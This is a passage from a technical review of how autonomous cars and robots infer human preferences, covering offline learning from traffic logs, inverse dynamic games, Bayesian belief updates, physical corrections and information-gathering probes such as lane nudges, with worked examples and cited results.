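One recording with the car 0.2 of the way in and the driver at 0.9 gives $\hat c = 0.5$. If the recorded cars never leave their lane, $u_R$ is always 0, so $c$ drops out of the likelihood and every value of $c$ fits equally well. Small intrusions help only a little. Estimating $c$ equally precisely takes 25 times as many recordings when the cars come 0.1 of the way in as when they come 0.5 of the way in.

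The automated cars around Sadigh's demonstrator followed precomputed routes. Because the demonstrator could not change those routes, trying to influence the cars was pointless, and it made sense to act like the follower in the model. When a car replans after every step, however, a driver who closes the gap may get it to back off.

The team set the distracted drivers' lower collision-avoidance weights by hand rather than learning them from recordings. They note that one could collect demonstrations while directly measuring the driver's internal state.

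### The case for recording first

Recordings of traffic are plentiful, whereas a car on the road may encounter any one driver for only a few seconds. The public dataset nuPlan holds more than 1,000 hours of driving. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 642,640 nine-second training scenarios from it.

Offline learning also avoids experimenting on people. A car that learns by nudging makes strangers take part in its tests, and Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether drivers would accept this.

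The third advantage matters most for the problem of influence. In the earlier example, the car's own merges changed how a yielding driver behaved, and the car misread the change as assertiveness. A robot cannot change the behaviour in data that were complete before it first moved, nor can it choose actions that push the estimate towards a convenient θ. But this protects only against the influence of the robot being trained. If other automated cars were on the road during recording, the data already include their effects on drivers. A fleet that retrains on its own logs also loses the protection after the first round.

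For a θ fitted offline to work in a live interaction, four premises have to hold:

1. The new person resembles the people in the recordings.
2. The person's reward is the same when the robot is present.
3. The features cover what the person cares about.
4. The recordings contain reactions to the things the robot will do.

### Other drivers, and the same driver beside a robot

Sadigh's offline fit gives all drivers the same weights. The thesis calls this an approximation and adds that even one driver's aggressiveness and attentiveness vary over time. The shared weights worked well enough for the user study, where ten other people reacted in the predicted direction, but predicting the direction is a weak test. Suppose that half of all drivers have $c = 0.1$ and half have $c = 0.9$. A fit to equal amounts of data from both groups gives 0.5, which is wrong for every driver. The car then expects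 to gain 0.3 from a full merge, when it will gain 0.7 with one kind of driver and lose 0.1 with the other. More recordings of the same mixture would only give the car more confidence in 0.5. Engineers can instead fit each driver separately and use the spread of weights as the car's initial belief, which it then updates on the road.

Driving data differs between places as well as between people. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, cite research that found large shifts between driving datasets. They trained their prediction models on four datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan, to simulate using a model outside the places where engineers collected its training data.

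The second premise is harder to check. Most traffic logs show people driving among other people, and Sagheb and colleagues cite work suggesting that drivers around automated cars form new expectations about how closely they can follow, and hold those cars more responsible for avoiding incidents. A driver who trusts the robot to brake will accept a smaller gap, so a θ fitted to human traffic will overestimate how much room the driver leaves, even if the driver dislikes crashes as much as before. Sadigh and colleagues go further and allow that probing could itself make a defensive driver more aggressive. A direct test would estimate the same drivers' weights once among people and once among robots, and compare them. If the weights differed, someone would still have to decide whether the robot should serve the old ones or the new ones.

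### What the features leave out

None of Sadigh's five features records who was there first. A driver might close the gap on a queue-jumper but make room for a car whose lane is ending. Because the model has only one weight for closeness to other cars, fitting it to both reactions will give a middling value that predicts neither. The error is then easy to mistake for a fact about how much this driver minds a collision.

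*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) makes the same objection, using the example of a robot arm that helps to build a chair. If the arm is given the angle of the chair leg and its distance from the chair as features, it can learn how much each matters, but it cannot learn that anything else matters. Mehta and Losey replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which they train to score a person's input above slightly altered versions of it. In their experiments, this method learned tasks more accurately than the baselines, especially new or unexpected ones.

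Their arm could also ask its teacher to rank a few movements when it was uncertain. A model fitted to old traffic logs can't get this feedback, so a richer reward depends more heavily on varied data. A reward with five weights and five formulas gives a definite prediction for a situation nobody recorded, though the prediction may be poor. Two large networks can fit the same recordings equally well but give different predictions for situations outside them.

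### Reactions that nobody recorded

Sadigh concedes that the automated cars behaved simply during the demonstrations. The planner later made the car straddle lanes and reverse at an intersection, and it had to predict how people would react to these maneuvers from the simpler encounters alone.

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) asks the question a planner needs answered, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that answering it by looking up what happened in logs when a car took that action can make the planner overconfident about its influence. They argue that the planner should treat its own plan as an intervention.

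The two types of driver in the merge example show why. Suppose they are equally common, but people read small cues from the other driver before nudging, so four out of five recorded nudges happen in front of a yielding driver. In the logs, the other driver brakes after a nudge with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$. A robot that cannot read the cues and nudges in front of everyone will see braking with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. The logs are accurate, but people chose to nudge when they expected to succeed. Sadigh's precomputed routes avoid this problem because those cars moved the same way whoever was beside them.

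Until recently, few benchmarks would have exposed such errors. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks typically score predictions that ignore what the automated car is about to do. Zhang and colleagues built a test that exposes these errors. They took 2,636 scenes from nuPlan and gave the automated car a different path from the one it had driven, such as another turn, a lane change or a sudden stop. A planning model proposed the paths. The team then used rules and manual checks to keep those that were physically feasible and forced others to react without making a crash unavoidable. When the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one collided with the car in 83.46% of scenes.

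The team then let models trained on the logs control the surrounding vehicles. The collision columns below give the average number of vehicles per scene that were at fault for hitting the automated car. In the middle column, the model controls every vehicle, including the automated car.

| Model | Average error against the log (m) | Collisions, model controls all vehicles | Collisions, car departs from the log |
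|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Replay of the log | – | – | 0.983 |

The models do react. SMART avoids about 86% of the collisions that replay produces, but it still has about eleven times as many as when it controls every vehicle. A close fit to the recordings also doesn't guarantee good reactions. VBD matches them much better than MTR does, yet it has more collisions once the car departs from them.

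Unfamiliar behaviour probably does not explain all of that elevenfold rise. The altered paths were chosen to create conflict, and a model that controls every vehicle can coordinate them all. The more serious limitation for preference learning is that nobody knows what the real drivers would have done. The benchmark measures safety, so a model in which everyone always gives way would score very well on collisions but be wrong about every assertive driver.

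Newer models score better on similar tests. When a separate planner drove the automated car, simulated traffic from *AutoWorld* (2026) collided with it about a third as often as traffic from an earlier model, Nexus. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates video of how a scene would unfold if the car acted differently, and people preferred its reactions to those of five other models in 96.0% of 623 comparisons. They were judging plausibility, though, and the training data contain the true reaction only to what the car actually did. The model also computes a single reaction for each scene and action. This may be enough for a planner, but a robot needs to predict how a yielding driver and an assertive one would each react in order to tell them apart.

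One way to avoid the problem of missing reactions is to make predictions only over periods too short for people to react. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lets the surrounding vehicles behave as they would have anyway, on the grounds that drivers need about a second to perceive and respond. This is reasonable for reconstructing the last moments before a crash, but it cannot be used to infer preferences, which only show in how drivers respond.

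### Influence learned from recorded play

The best evidence that recordings can support new behaviour comes from *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023). The study used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players fetch ingredients, cook soup, plate it and deliver it. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without letting it try anything out. The agent uses these records to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, a version that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, so that the agent is less likely to choose actions it has little evidence about.

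The first dataset held 20 games between two people, each 1,200 steps long, and five more in which one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters and the other did not know this. The researchers then changed the goal so that a soup counted double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. They recalculated the rewards in the old recordings to match, trained the agent, and had ten people play with it for 30 runs of 400 steps per kitchen and method. The agent outscored two agents that imitated the recorded players and one that had trained in a simulator of the game.

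In the first kitchen, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues confirmed that this sequence never occurred in the recordings. But in some recorded games a player had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and a player might also pick up a nearby plate. The learning algorithm combined these two behaviors.

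In a second experiment, the agent tried to influence its partner's strategy, using 20 recorded games for each of two other kitchens. It estimated the strategy from the last few steps of play and blocked the way to the onions only while its partner seemed to be heading for them. It scored higher than versions that didn't estimate the strategy. When the researchers replaced the human with a program that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the advantage came from changing what people did. The first experiment had no such control. Its rewards were higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which the researchers cite as evidence of influence, but the increase could also have occurred because people get used to a kitchen and no soup is ready at the start of a game.

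These results relax the fourth premise. The recordings need only contain people's reactions to each situation the robot's new manoeuvre creates, not the manoeuvre itself. This works in *Overcooked* because people respond to a plate on a counter the same way however it got there. On a road, people's responses often depend on why a car is where it is. A driver may make room for a car that has drifted over the line but close the gap on one in the same position that seems to be testing them.

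The researchers also supplied the agent's goal, so it learned what its partners would do without having to work out what they wanted. Hong and colleagues warn that this kind of influence can do harm when the agent has the wrong objective, and a good model of how people react does not prevent that.

### A better model leads away from its own data

Suppose that in every recording of the one-dimensional merge, the car came at most 0.3 of the way into the driver's lane, and that the fit correctly found $c = 0.5$ over that range. As before, a planner that ignores the driver's reaction backs out from 0.3, while one that uses it moves all the way in, expecting the driver to slow to 0.5 and the merge to earn 0.3. But no recording shows how drivers react to a car that far into their lane. If they slow a little for any car but never go below 0.85, the model still fits every recording, yet the full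 merge loses 0.05.

Engineers improve the response model so that the robot can act on it, but acting on it takes the robot into situations where nobody has checked the model. The planner worsens this problem because it searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, which favours plans whose reward the model overestimates.

Accuracy on old logs is therefore a weak guide to how well a robot will drive. Bouzidi and colleagues connected several prediction models to two planners and found that more accurate predictions did not always produce better driving. In some cases, a model with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. This mismatch appeared even though the simulated traffic only replayed the log and did not react to the car.

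Engineers can limit the problem by keeping the robot close to what the recordings cover, as conservative Q-learning does, though this rules out some manoeuvres that might have worked. They can also train against simulated drivers. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) learns a model of driver behaviour with a form of inverse reinforcement learning and runs it forward alongside the car's plan, so that the simulated drivers respond to the plan and to one another. The car's paths are still fixed by hand, so the model is never exposed to a planner that exploits its errors. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) mixes reactive simulated vehicles with others that replay the log, which keeps part of each scene tied to recorded behaviour. But if the simulated drivers learned from the same logs, they have the same gaps in coverage.

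New data from people who have met the new robot fills the gaps. Engineers can deploy the robot, record people's reactions, refit θ and repeat. From the second round on, though, the robot's behaviour has affected the recordings, so it can also influence the estimate of θ.

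## Estimating preferences during the interaction

The robot can also refit θ several times a second while it drives, using the behaviour of the driver beside it. It then learns about one person instead of an average over many, and it sees reactions to its own manoeuvres, which older logs don't contain. However, it has only a few seconds of noisy data, and much of what the driver does in that time is a reaction to the robot or an attempt to change what the robot does next.

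Estimating the human's preferences during the interaction is an inverse game. An inverse solver searches for reward parameters that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium, whereas a forward solver starts with every agent's reward parameters and computes how the agents will act.

### Why it is not enough to fit one agent at a time

In the one-dimensional merge, a driver with $c = 0.5$ slows from 1 to 0.85 when the car is 0.3 of the way into the lane. An estimator that leaves the car out of the driver's reward will infer that the driver prefers a speed of 0.85. The offline fit includes the car's position and correctly returns $\hat c = 0.15/0.3 = 0.5$.

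Including the car's position does not help if the driver expects to influence it. Suppose the driver expects the car to back out by 0.03 for every 0.1 of extra speed, so that $u_R = 0.6 - 0.3\,u_H$. The driver's best speed is then exactly 1, with the car 0.3 of the way in. A fit that treats the car's position as fixed gives $\hat c = 0/0.3 = 0$, which would mean the driver does not mind the car. But the driver minds it as much as before and is holding speed to make it back out.

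People also act on what they expect to happen later. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) simulates two vehicles crossing an open space, where one turns left early to avoid meeting the other further on. An estimator that uses only the recorded steps can fit this early turn only by putting an extremely large weight on keeping apart, and it then predicts that the vehicles will rush away from each other. If the model includes the later encounter, a modest weight is enough to explain the turn.

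### Equilibrium conditions as constraints

Peters and colleagues assume that the agents are in an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each agent picks its whole sequence of controls at the start and takes the other's sequence as given. At this equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost (the negative of its reward) by changing its controls slightly. This condition gives equations that relate the weights to the behaviour.

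Their running example has two players who move in a plane. The state $x_t$ holds both players' positions and velocities, and each player $i$ controls its own acceleration $u_t^i$. The cost adds a quadratic penalty on the state, with weight $\theta_Q^i$, to a quadratic penalty on effort, with weight $\theta_R^i$. The matrices $Q^i$ and $R^i$ inside the penalties are known. At every time step, an equilibrium satisfies

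$$0 = \theta_Q^i Q^i x_t + \lambda_{t-1}^i - A^\top \lambda_t^i$$

$$0 = \theta_R^i R^i u_t^i - B^{i\top} \lambda_t^i$$

$$0 = x_{t+1} - A x_t - B^1 u_t^1 - B^2 u_t^2$$

The third equation describes the physics, with $A$ and $B^i$ determining how the state and the controls produce the next state. The variable $\lambda_t^i$ measures how much player $i$'s remaining cost would fall if the next state shifted a little. Under the second equation, each player accelerates until the cost of a little more effort equals the later cost it would save. The first equation uses the value of a shift at one step to compute its value at the previous step.

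To estimate the weights, the method stacks all these equations into one condition $G = 0$ and solves

$$\max_{\theta,\,x,\,u,\,\lambda}\; p(y \mid x, u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x, u, \lambda; \theta) = 0$$

where $y$ is the noisy sensor data. The solver adjusts the weights and its estimate of the true paths at the same time, until it finds an equilibrium that passes as close as possible to the data. It can fill in speeds that no sensor measured, because only some speeds fit an equilibrium. To rule out all-zero weights, which would again explain any behaviour, Peters and colleagues keep the weights in the example above a small positive number and make them sum to one.

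Both factors in the product $\theta_Q^i x_t$ are unknown, so the problem is non-convex even in this simple game, and the solver may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. If the sensors recorded every state and control exactly, $x_t$ would be known and the equations would become linear. They would also separate, so one could fit each player alone, given the other's recorded path, and get the right answer. The joint method is most useful when the data are noisy or incomplete, because each player's path then helps to reconstruct the other's.

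This method does not help with the driver who holds speed to push the car back. It would also estimate $c$ as 0, because in an open-loop equilibrium neither agent expects to change what the other does. A feedback equilibrium allows for such a driver, because each agent takes as given the other's rule for reacting to the state.

For online use, Peters and colleagues estimate preferences over a moving time window, which in their highway test covers the last 5 seconds and the next 10. Only the past segment has to match data, but the equilibrium conditions apply to the whole window. The future segment is the method's prediction. It also affects the estimated weights, so an early left turn can count as preparation for a later encounter. The solver runs again as the window moves forward.

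### How well the weights can be recovered

The comparison method in these tests first estimates the paths without considering the game, then picks the weights that come closest to satisfying the equilibrium conditions on those paths. Peters and colleagues ran this two-stage method and the joint method on 880 simulated recordings of two vehicles avoiding each other, 40 at each of 22 noise levels. Without noise, both methods recovered the weights. The two-stage method got worse quickly as noise grew, and in 104 of the 880 cases its weights defined a game that the solver could not solve. That number rose to 218 when the sensors did not measure speed, while the joint method had no such failures in either case.

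In the online version of the test, each method was given 5 to 15 steps of a 25-step encounter and predicted the next 10. The joint method predicted better from 5 steps than the two-stage method did from 15, though it took longer to compute. Given complete recordings of a simulated highway with five cars, where each driver has a preferred lane and speed, the joint method again recovered the weights more accurately than the two-stage method. The online highway run was only a demonstration, without error figures.

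All the simulated drivers played the kind of equilibrium the estimator assumes, with costs built from the same terms. The results therefore show that the estimator can recover the weights when its model is right. People's weights may be much harder to recover, given how badly Nash equilibrium predicted the choices that Zhu and colleagues collected.

Collisions also become a problem with more agents. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2023 method with a new one that uses feedback equilibria and learns the weights beforehand from 500 expert trajectories. With two agents, neither method had a collision, and the older one estimated the weights more accurately. In a five-car merge, the older method had 3 collisions and the newer one had none. With 20 agents, the older method had 15 and the newer one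 had 4, while a planner that assumed everyone else would keep a constant velocity had 12. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback equilibria.

### One best guess or a range of them

The methods described so far return a single estimate of θ. Earlier online methods often kept a belief over θ instead. A particle filter holds many candidate values of θ, solves the game for each one and gives more weight to those that predict the next observation well. The computation required grows quickly as candidates are added. LUCIDGames, which Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester published in 2021, uses an unscented Kalman filter, which needs only a few well-chosen candidates. But its belief has a single peak, so it cannot represent a driver who will either yield or hold speed but will not do anything in between.

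Keeping a full belief matters for safety because a single best guess leaves out the other possibilities. In the two-driver example, the car's belief that the driver was "yielding" was 0.82 after the nudge. If the car treats "yielding" as certain, it calculates a 10% chance that the driver will not brake for a second nudge, compared with 23% if it uses the whole belief.

*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu et al., 2026) computes such a belief with neural networks. One network turns the last 15 steps of motion into a distribution over a hidden code, and another turns each code into a value of θ. A game solver then computes the equilibrium for that θ, and training adjusts the networks until these equilibria reproduce the observed motion. The training data do not need to include the true θ. On the road, the car runs only the networks, and drawing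 1,000 samples of θ takes about 7 milliseconds.

Jain and colleagues tested this at a simulated intersection, where an oncoming driver either goes straight or turns left across the robot's path. The robot has to infer a goal rather than a preference, but the inference works the same way. Before the driver reaches the intersection, both goals explain the motion about equally well, so a maximum-likelihood method, which picks the single θ that best fits the data, returns a more or less arbitrary answer. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did in runs where the robot knew the goal.

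| What the robot plans with | Driver turns left and arrives first | Driver turns left, robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole belief | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The peak of the belief | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting point | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting point drawn from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A sample from the learned prior, ignoring this driver | 17.83% | 7.59% |

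In the more dangerous case, maximum likelihood was hardly safer than ignoring the driver's behaviour. Combining the prior with the observations produced most of the improvement in safety, and planning with the whole belief added a little more. When the driver went straight, however, the robot that planned with the peak of the belief was the most efficient, while the one that used the whole belief was sometimes more cautious than it needed to be. Conditions were also ideal for the prior, because the training and test drivers came from the same distribution.

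Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, get a belief without neural networks. They assume a feedback equilibrium and write its conditions so that they are linear in the unknown weights $w$. Each new sample then gives an equation $y = \Phi w + \text{noise}$, where $\Phi$ and $y$ come from the measured motion. If the belief is Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, the update has a closed form:

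$$m' = m + K\,(y - \Phi m) \qquad\qquad K = S\Phi^\top\big(\Phi S \Phi^\top + \Sigma\big)^{-1}$$

The bracketed term $y - \Phi m$ is the difference between what happened and the prediction from the old belief. The gain $K$ sets how far that difference moves the estimate, and it is larger when the belief is more uncertain or the noise $\Sigma$ is lower. Each update needs only the latest sample, so the robot can discard earlier ones.

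After 30 samples from a simulated game, Bianchin and colleagues forecast the other player's next 6 seconds and drew an envelope around the predicted paths. With 99% confidence, the probability that a path drawn from the belief leaves this envelope is at most 5.31%. The guarantee applies only to paths drawn from the belief, so it does not cover a person whose behaviour the model cannot represent. The true weights in the simulation also came from the distribution used as the prior.

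### What observation leaves undetermined

If a driver's weights all double, the driver's best action stays the same, so actions alone do not reveal the scale of the weights. *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes and colleagues, 2025) proves that costs in its class of games can be recovered up to a common factor, provided that the recordings are varied enough and a certain matrix has nearly full rank. Bianchin and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing one weight by hand. In the noisily rational model, the scale cannot be separated from the rationality coefficient β, since doubling θ and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. A robot can therefore learn how a person trades speed against distance, but not whether one person cares more about both than another does.

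Even the ratios cannot always be recovered. The rank condition requires each player to directly control every dimension of the state. Drivers control acceleration directly but position only indirectly, so a standard model of a car fails the condition. Peters and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the form of each penalty and estimating only a few weights. Some weights cannot be learned from an open-loop equilibrium at all. If player 1 also cares how hard player 2 has to work, the weight on player 2's effort appears in none of player 1's conditions, because player 1 takes that effort as given, so a considerate driver would look the same as an indifferent one. The weight does appear in a feedback equilibrium, and Günther and colleagues estimate it along with other parameters.

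**The estimator may assume the wrong equilibrium.** Suppose a driver with $c = 0.5$ in the one-dimensional merge is playing the equilibrium in which the car stays out, and so holds a speed of 1, while the estimator assumes the one in which the car moves in. Only $c = 0$ explains a speed of 1 beside a car that is fully in the lane, so the estimator gets the driver's cost wrong. Bansal and colleagues inferred the equilibrium but took the agents' costs as known. The methods in this section estimate the costs and rely on the solver to find the equilibrium the agents are playing.

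**What the person thinks the robot wants.** A driver's actions depend on the driver's own θ and on the driver's estimate of the robot's θ. In the one-dimensional merge, the robot car gains from moving in only if the driver goes slower than 0.8. A driver with $c = 0.5$ might think that the car is more timid and gains only if the driver goes slower than 0.4. Even a full merge would slow this driver only to 0.5, so the driver expects the car to stay out and drives at 1. A driver with $c = 0$ who understands the car perfectly also drives at 1.

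Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, try to tell such cases apart. A level-1 method assumes that the agents know one another's objectives and that only the observer has to infer them. In their level-2 model, each agent has its own parameters and an estimate of everyone else's. Each agent solves the game defined by these parameters and plays its own part of the solution. Because the agents may be solving different games, their joint behaviour need not be an equilibrium of any single game. For linear-quadratic games, Khan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of the best level-1 explanation. The bound depends on how much the agents' games differ.

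In the main example, two simulated cars want the same lane, and each is wrong about where the other is going. If these errors are large enough, the cars block each other, and a level-1 observer could conclude that both want to stay where they are. The level-2 method also started with a wrong explanation, that each car believed the other was heading for the middle of the road. This explanation accounted for the deadlock, and because the problem is non-convex, there can be several such local solutions. Once one car began to change lanes, the method quickly found the mistaken estimate that car actually held. It only partly recovered the other car's estimate, because the cars' behaviour no longer depended on it after they had separated.

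Both methods eventually found the cars' true target lanes, but the level-2 method also revealed why the cars had been stuck, which helps a robot choose what to do during the deadlock. The robot should yield if the driver wants the lane, but it can make its own intention clearer if the driver is merely misjudging it.

### Corrections by hand

A robot arm gets a more direct kind of online evidence when the person beside it takes hold of it and changes its path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) treats such a push as a deliberate action that carries information about θ. In the simplest version, the robot compares the features $f$ of the path it had planned with those of the corrected path:

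$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\big(f_{\text{corrected}} - f_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

If a push moves the arm 0.2 m further from a laptop, the weight on distance from the laptop rises by $0.2\,\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The same push probably makes the path longer too, so the robot may also learn that the person likes long paths. A 2018 follow-up, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, deals with this by changing only one weight per correction.

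The robot also influences this evidence, because people correct only what it does. A push shows that the person prefers the new path to the planned one, but they may prefer a third path that the robot never came close to.

The timing of a person's intervention is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm during pick-and-place tasks. One model learned from how people corrected the arm, assuming that each point of the new path was better than the corresponding point of the old plan. Another learned from when they corrected it, assuming that the arm's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until the person intervened. During model selection, the timing model predicted the time until the next intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the correction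 model. The correction model was better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go.

Together, the two models did about as well on each task as the better one alone, and they did not do significantly worse with people whose data they had never seen. This test is stronger than the simulations above in one respect, because real people made the corrections. But Wang's models worked on recordings and had the true goals during training. Nobody has yet checked whether an arm using them live would need fewer corrections, or whether people would correct an arm differently once it began to adapt.

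### A population prior updated for one person

Wang's models learn from many people how to interpret a correction, then apply this to someone new. Jain and colleagues do the same for driving, learning a population prior offline and updating it for each driver. Their collision rates were about equally high with the prior alone and with the current driver's data alone, which shows why a robot needs both.

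Someone still has to decide how strong the prior should be. Take the one-dimensional merge again and let the driver's speed vary randomly around the best reply, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$. The prior for $c$ is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation $s$. After $n$ observations with the car at $u_R$, the estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and this driver's data, and the weight on the data is

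$$\frac{n\,u_R^2/\sigma^2}{1/s^2 + n\,u_R^2/\sigma^2}$$

A full merge earns the car $c - 0.2$, so the car should try it only if its estimate of $c$ is above 0.2. The table compares two priors when the car is 0.3 of the way in.

| | Narrow prior, s = 0.1 | Wide prior, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the driver's data after one observation | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Observations until the average estimate for an assertive driver (c = 0.1) falls below 0.2 | 34 | 3 |
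| Chance that one noisy observation makes the car give up on a driver with c = 0.5 | almost none | 6% |

With the narrow prior, the car drives steadily but learns slowly, and for 33 observations it would still choose to merge in front of someone who won't make room. The wide prior prevents that mistake but makes the car's driving more erratic. In the earlier population, where half the drivers had $c = 0.1$ and half had $c = 0.9$, the true standard deviation of $c$ was 0.4. Engineers who fit all drivers together and use the precision of that fit to set the prior's width will make the prior far too narrow.

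The estimate also depends on the shape of the prior. If the prior allows only $c = 0.1$ or $c = 0.9$, and the driver slows only to 0.97, as a driver with $c = 0.1$ would on average, a single observation raises the probability that $c = 0.1$ from 0.5 to 0.95. With the wide Gaussian prior, which has the same mean and spread, the estimate of $c$ after that observation is still 0.26, so the car would go ahead. A sharp prior is also dangerous, because no amount of data can move the robot's estimate to a value that the prior has ruled out.

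The robot also has to decide how long to trust old observations. Bianchin and colleagues assume that θ is fixed, so their gain shrinks as samples accumulate, and late samples barely change the estimate. If the person may change, the robot can multiply the weight of all past evidence by a factor below 1 at each new observation. Suppose a driver with $c = 0.9$ becomes impatient and now has $c = 0.1$. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate falls below 0.2 after about 20 observations, and with 0.99 it takes about 207. But the estimate is noisier with the smaller factor. Even when the driver is perfectly consistent, its standard deviation is about 0.08 with a factor of 0.9, compared with 0.02 with 0.99. Peters and colleagues discard old evidence abruptly, using a moving window that gives full weight to the last 5 seconds and none to anything earlier.

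Forgetting does the most harm when new observations are uninformative. While the car keeps to its own lane, $u_R$ is 0 and the driver's speed gives no information about $c$, but the old evidence continues to fade. With a factor of 0.9, the car loses 99% of that evidence in 44 steps, and the next noisy observation then almost entirely determines the estimate. A safer design lets the belief return gradually to the population prior.

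That design has a side effect. If the estimate of $c$ is too high, the car tries to merge, the driver doesn't make room and the estimate comes down. If noise has pushed the estimate below 0.2, the car stays out and gets no evidence to correct it. As the belief drifts back towards 0.5, the car eventually tries again. The merge may fail if the driver really is assertive, but without trying, the car would not find out that it had misjudged a driver who would have let it in.

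## Actions chosen to reveal preferences

In the methods so far, the car acts to get somewhere and learns what the driver wants as a by-product, by watching what the driver does and updating its belief. Roboticists call this passive estimation. The car can instead probe, which means picking a manoeuvre partly because the driver's reaction will reveal something about the driver. People do this when they drift towards the next lane to see whether a gap opens.

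### How much a nudge can reveal

To compare probes, the robot needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\log_2 b(\theta)$$

Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely. Information gain is the amount by which the robot expects entropy to fall if it takes action $u_R$:

$$IG(u_R) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_{u_H}\big[H(b')\big]$$

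The robot has to choose before it sees the reaction, so it averages over the reactions it thinks possible.

In the merge with two kinds of driver, the car starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After a nudge, the driver brakes with probability 0.55, which moves the belief in "yielding" to 0.82 and leaves 0.68 bits. With probability 0.45 the driver does not brake, which moves the belief to 0.11 and leaves 0.50 bits. The information gain is therefore

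$$1 - (0.55 \times 0.68 + 0.45 \times 0.50) \approx 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

If the car keeps its lane, the belief cannot move, so the gain is 0.

The information gain is an average over the human's possible reactions, so a single reaction can leave the robot less certain than before. For example, if a car is 90% sure that a driver is the yielding type and then sees that the driver doesn't brake, its confidence drops to 53%.

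Statisticians call the same quantity the mutual information between the hidden parameters and the observation. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that mutual information is a special case of a broader measure that accounts for the order in which a robot acts, observes and updates its belief. Engineers can therefore use one information term with many kinds of model instead of deriving a new one for each.

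### A bonus for information

Sadigh and colleagues put information gain directly into the car's reward:

$$r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The term $r_{\text{goal}}$ scores ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, and λ, which the team chose by experiment, sets the weight of driving relative to learning. Over a whole plan, all but the first and last entropy terms cancel, so apart from $r_{\text{goal}}$ the car looks for the plan that ends with the lowest expected entropy. It scores and improves plans with the same best-response model and derivative as before, but averages over driver types according to its current belief.

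A car that could plan exactly over its future beliefs would not need the bonus, because its plan would already account for how much information helps with the task. Suppose a full merge has a reward of 0.7 with a yielding driver and -0.1 with an assertive one, and staying out has a reward of 0. Merging straight away has an expected reward of 0.30. Nudging first and merging only if the driver brakes raises it to 0.305, a gain of 0.005. If the reward for merging in front of an assertive driver is -0.7 instead, the expected reward is 0 for merging straight away and 0.245 for nudging first.

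If the time and comfort lost to the nudge are worth 0.05, the car should nudge only in the second case. But the nudge yields 0.40 bits in both cases, so a fixed bonus per bit would make the car nudge in both or in neither.

### The 2016 probing study

Sadigh's team tested the planner in three scenarios. In the first, the car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it on a highway. In the second, it braked slightly in front of a driver in the same lane. In the third, it inched into an intersection as a driver approached. The team compared it with a passive car, which updated its belief by the same rule but whose reward depended only on avoiding collisions. The passive car stayed in its lane in the first scenario, drove straight on in the second and waited at the intersection in the third.

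Both cars estimated whether the driver was attentive or distracted. With simulated drivers who behaved exactly as the model assumed, the active car's estimates were more accurate in every scenario, and the passive car sometimes settled on the wrong driver type.

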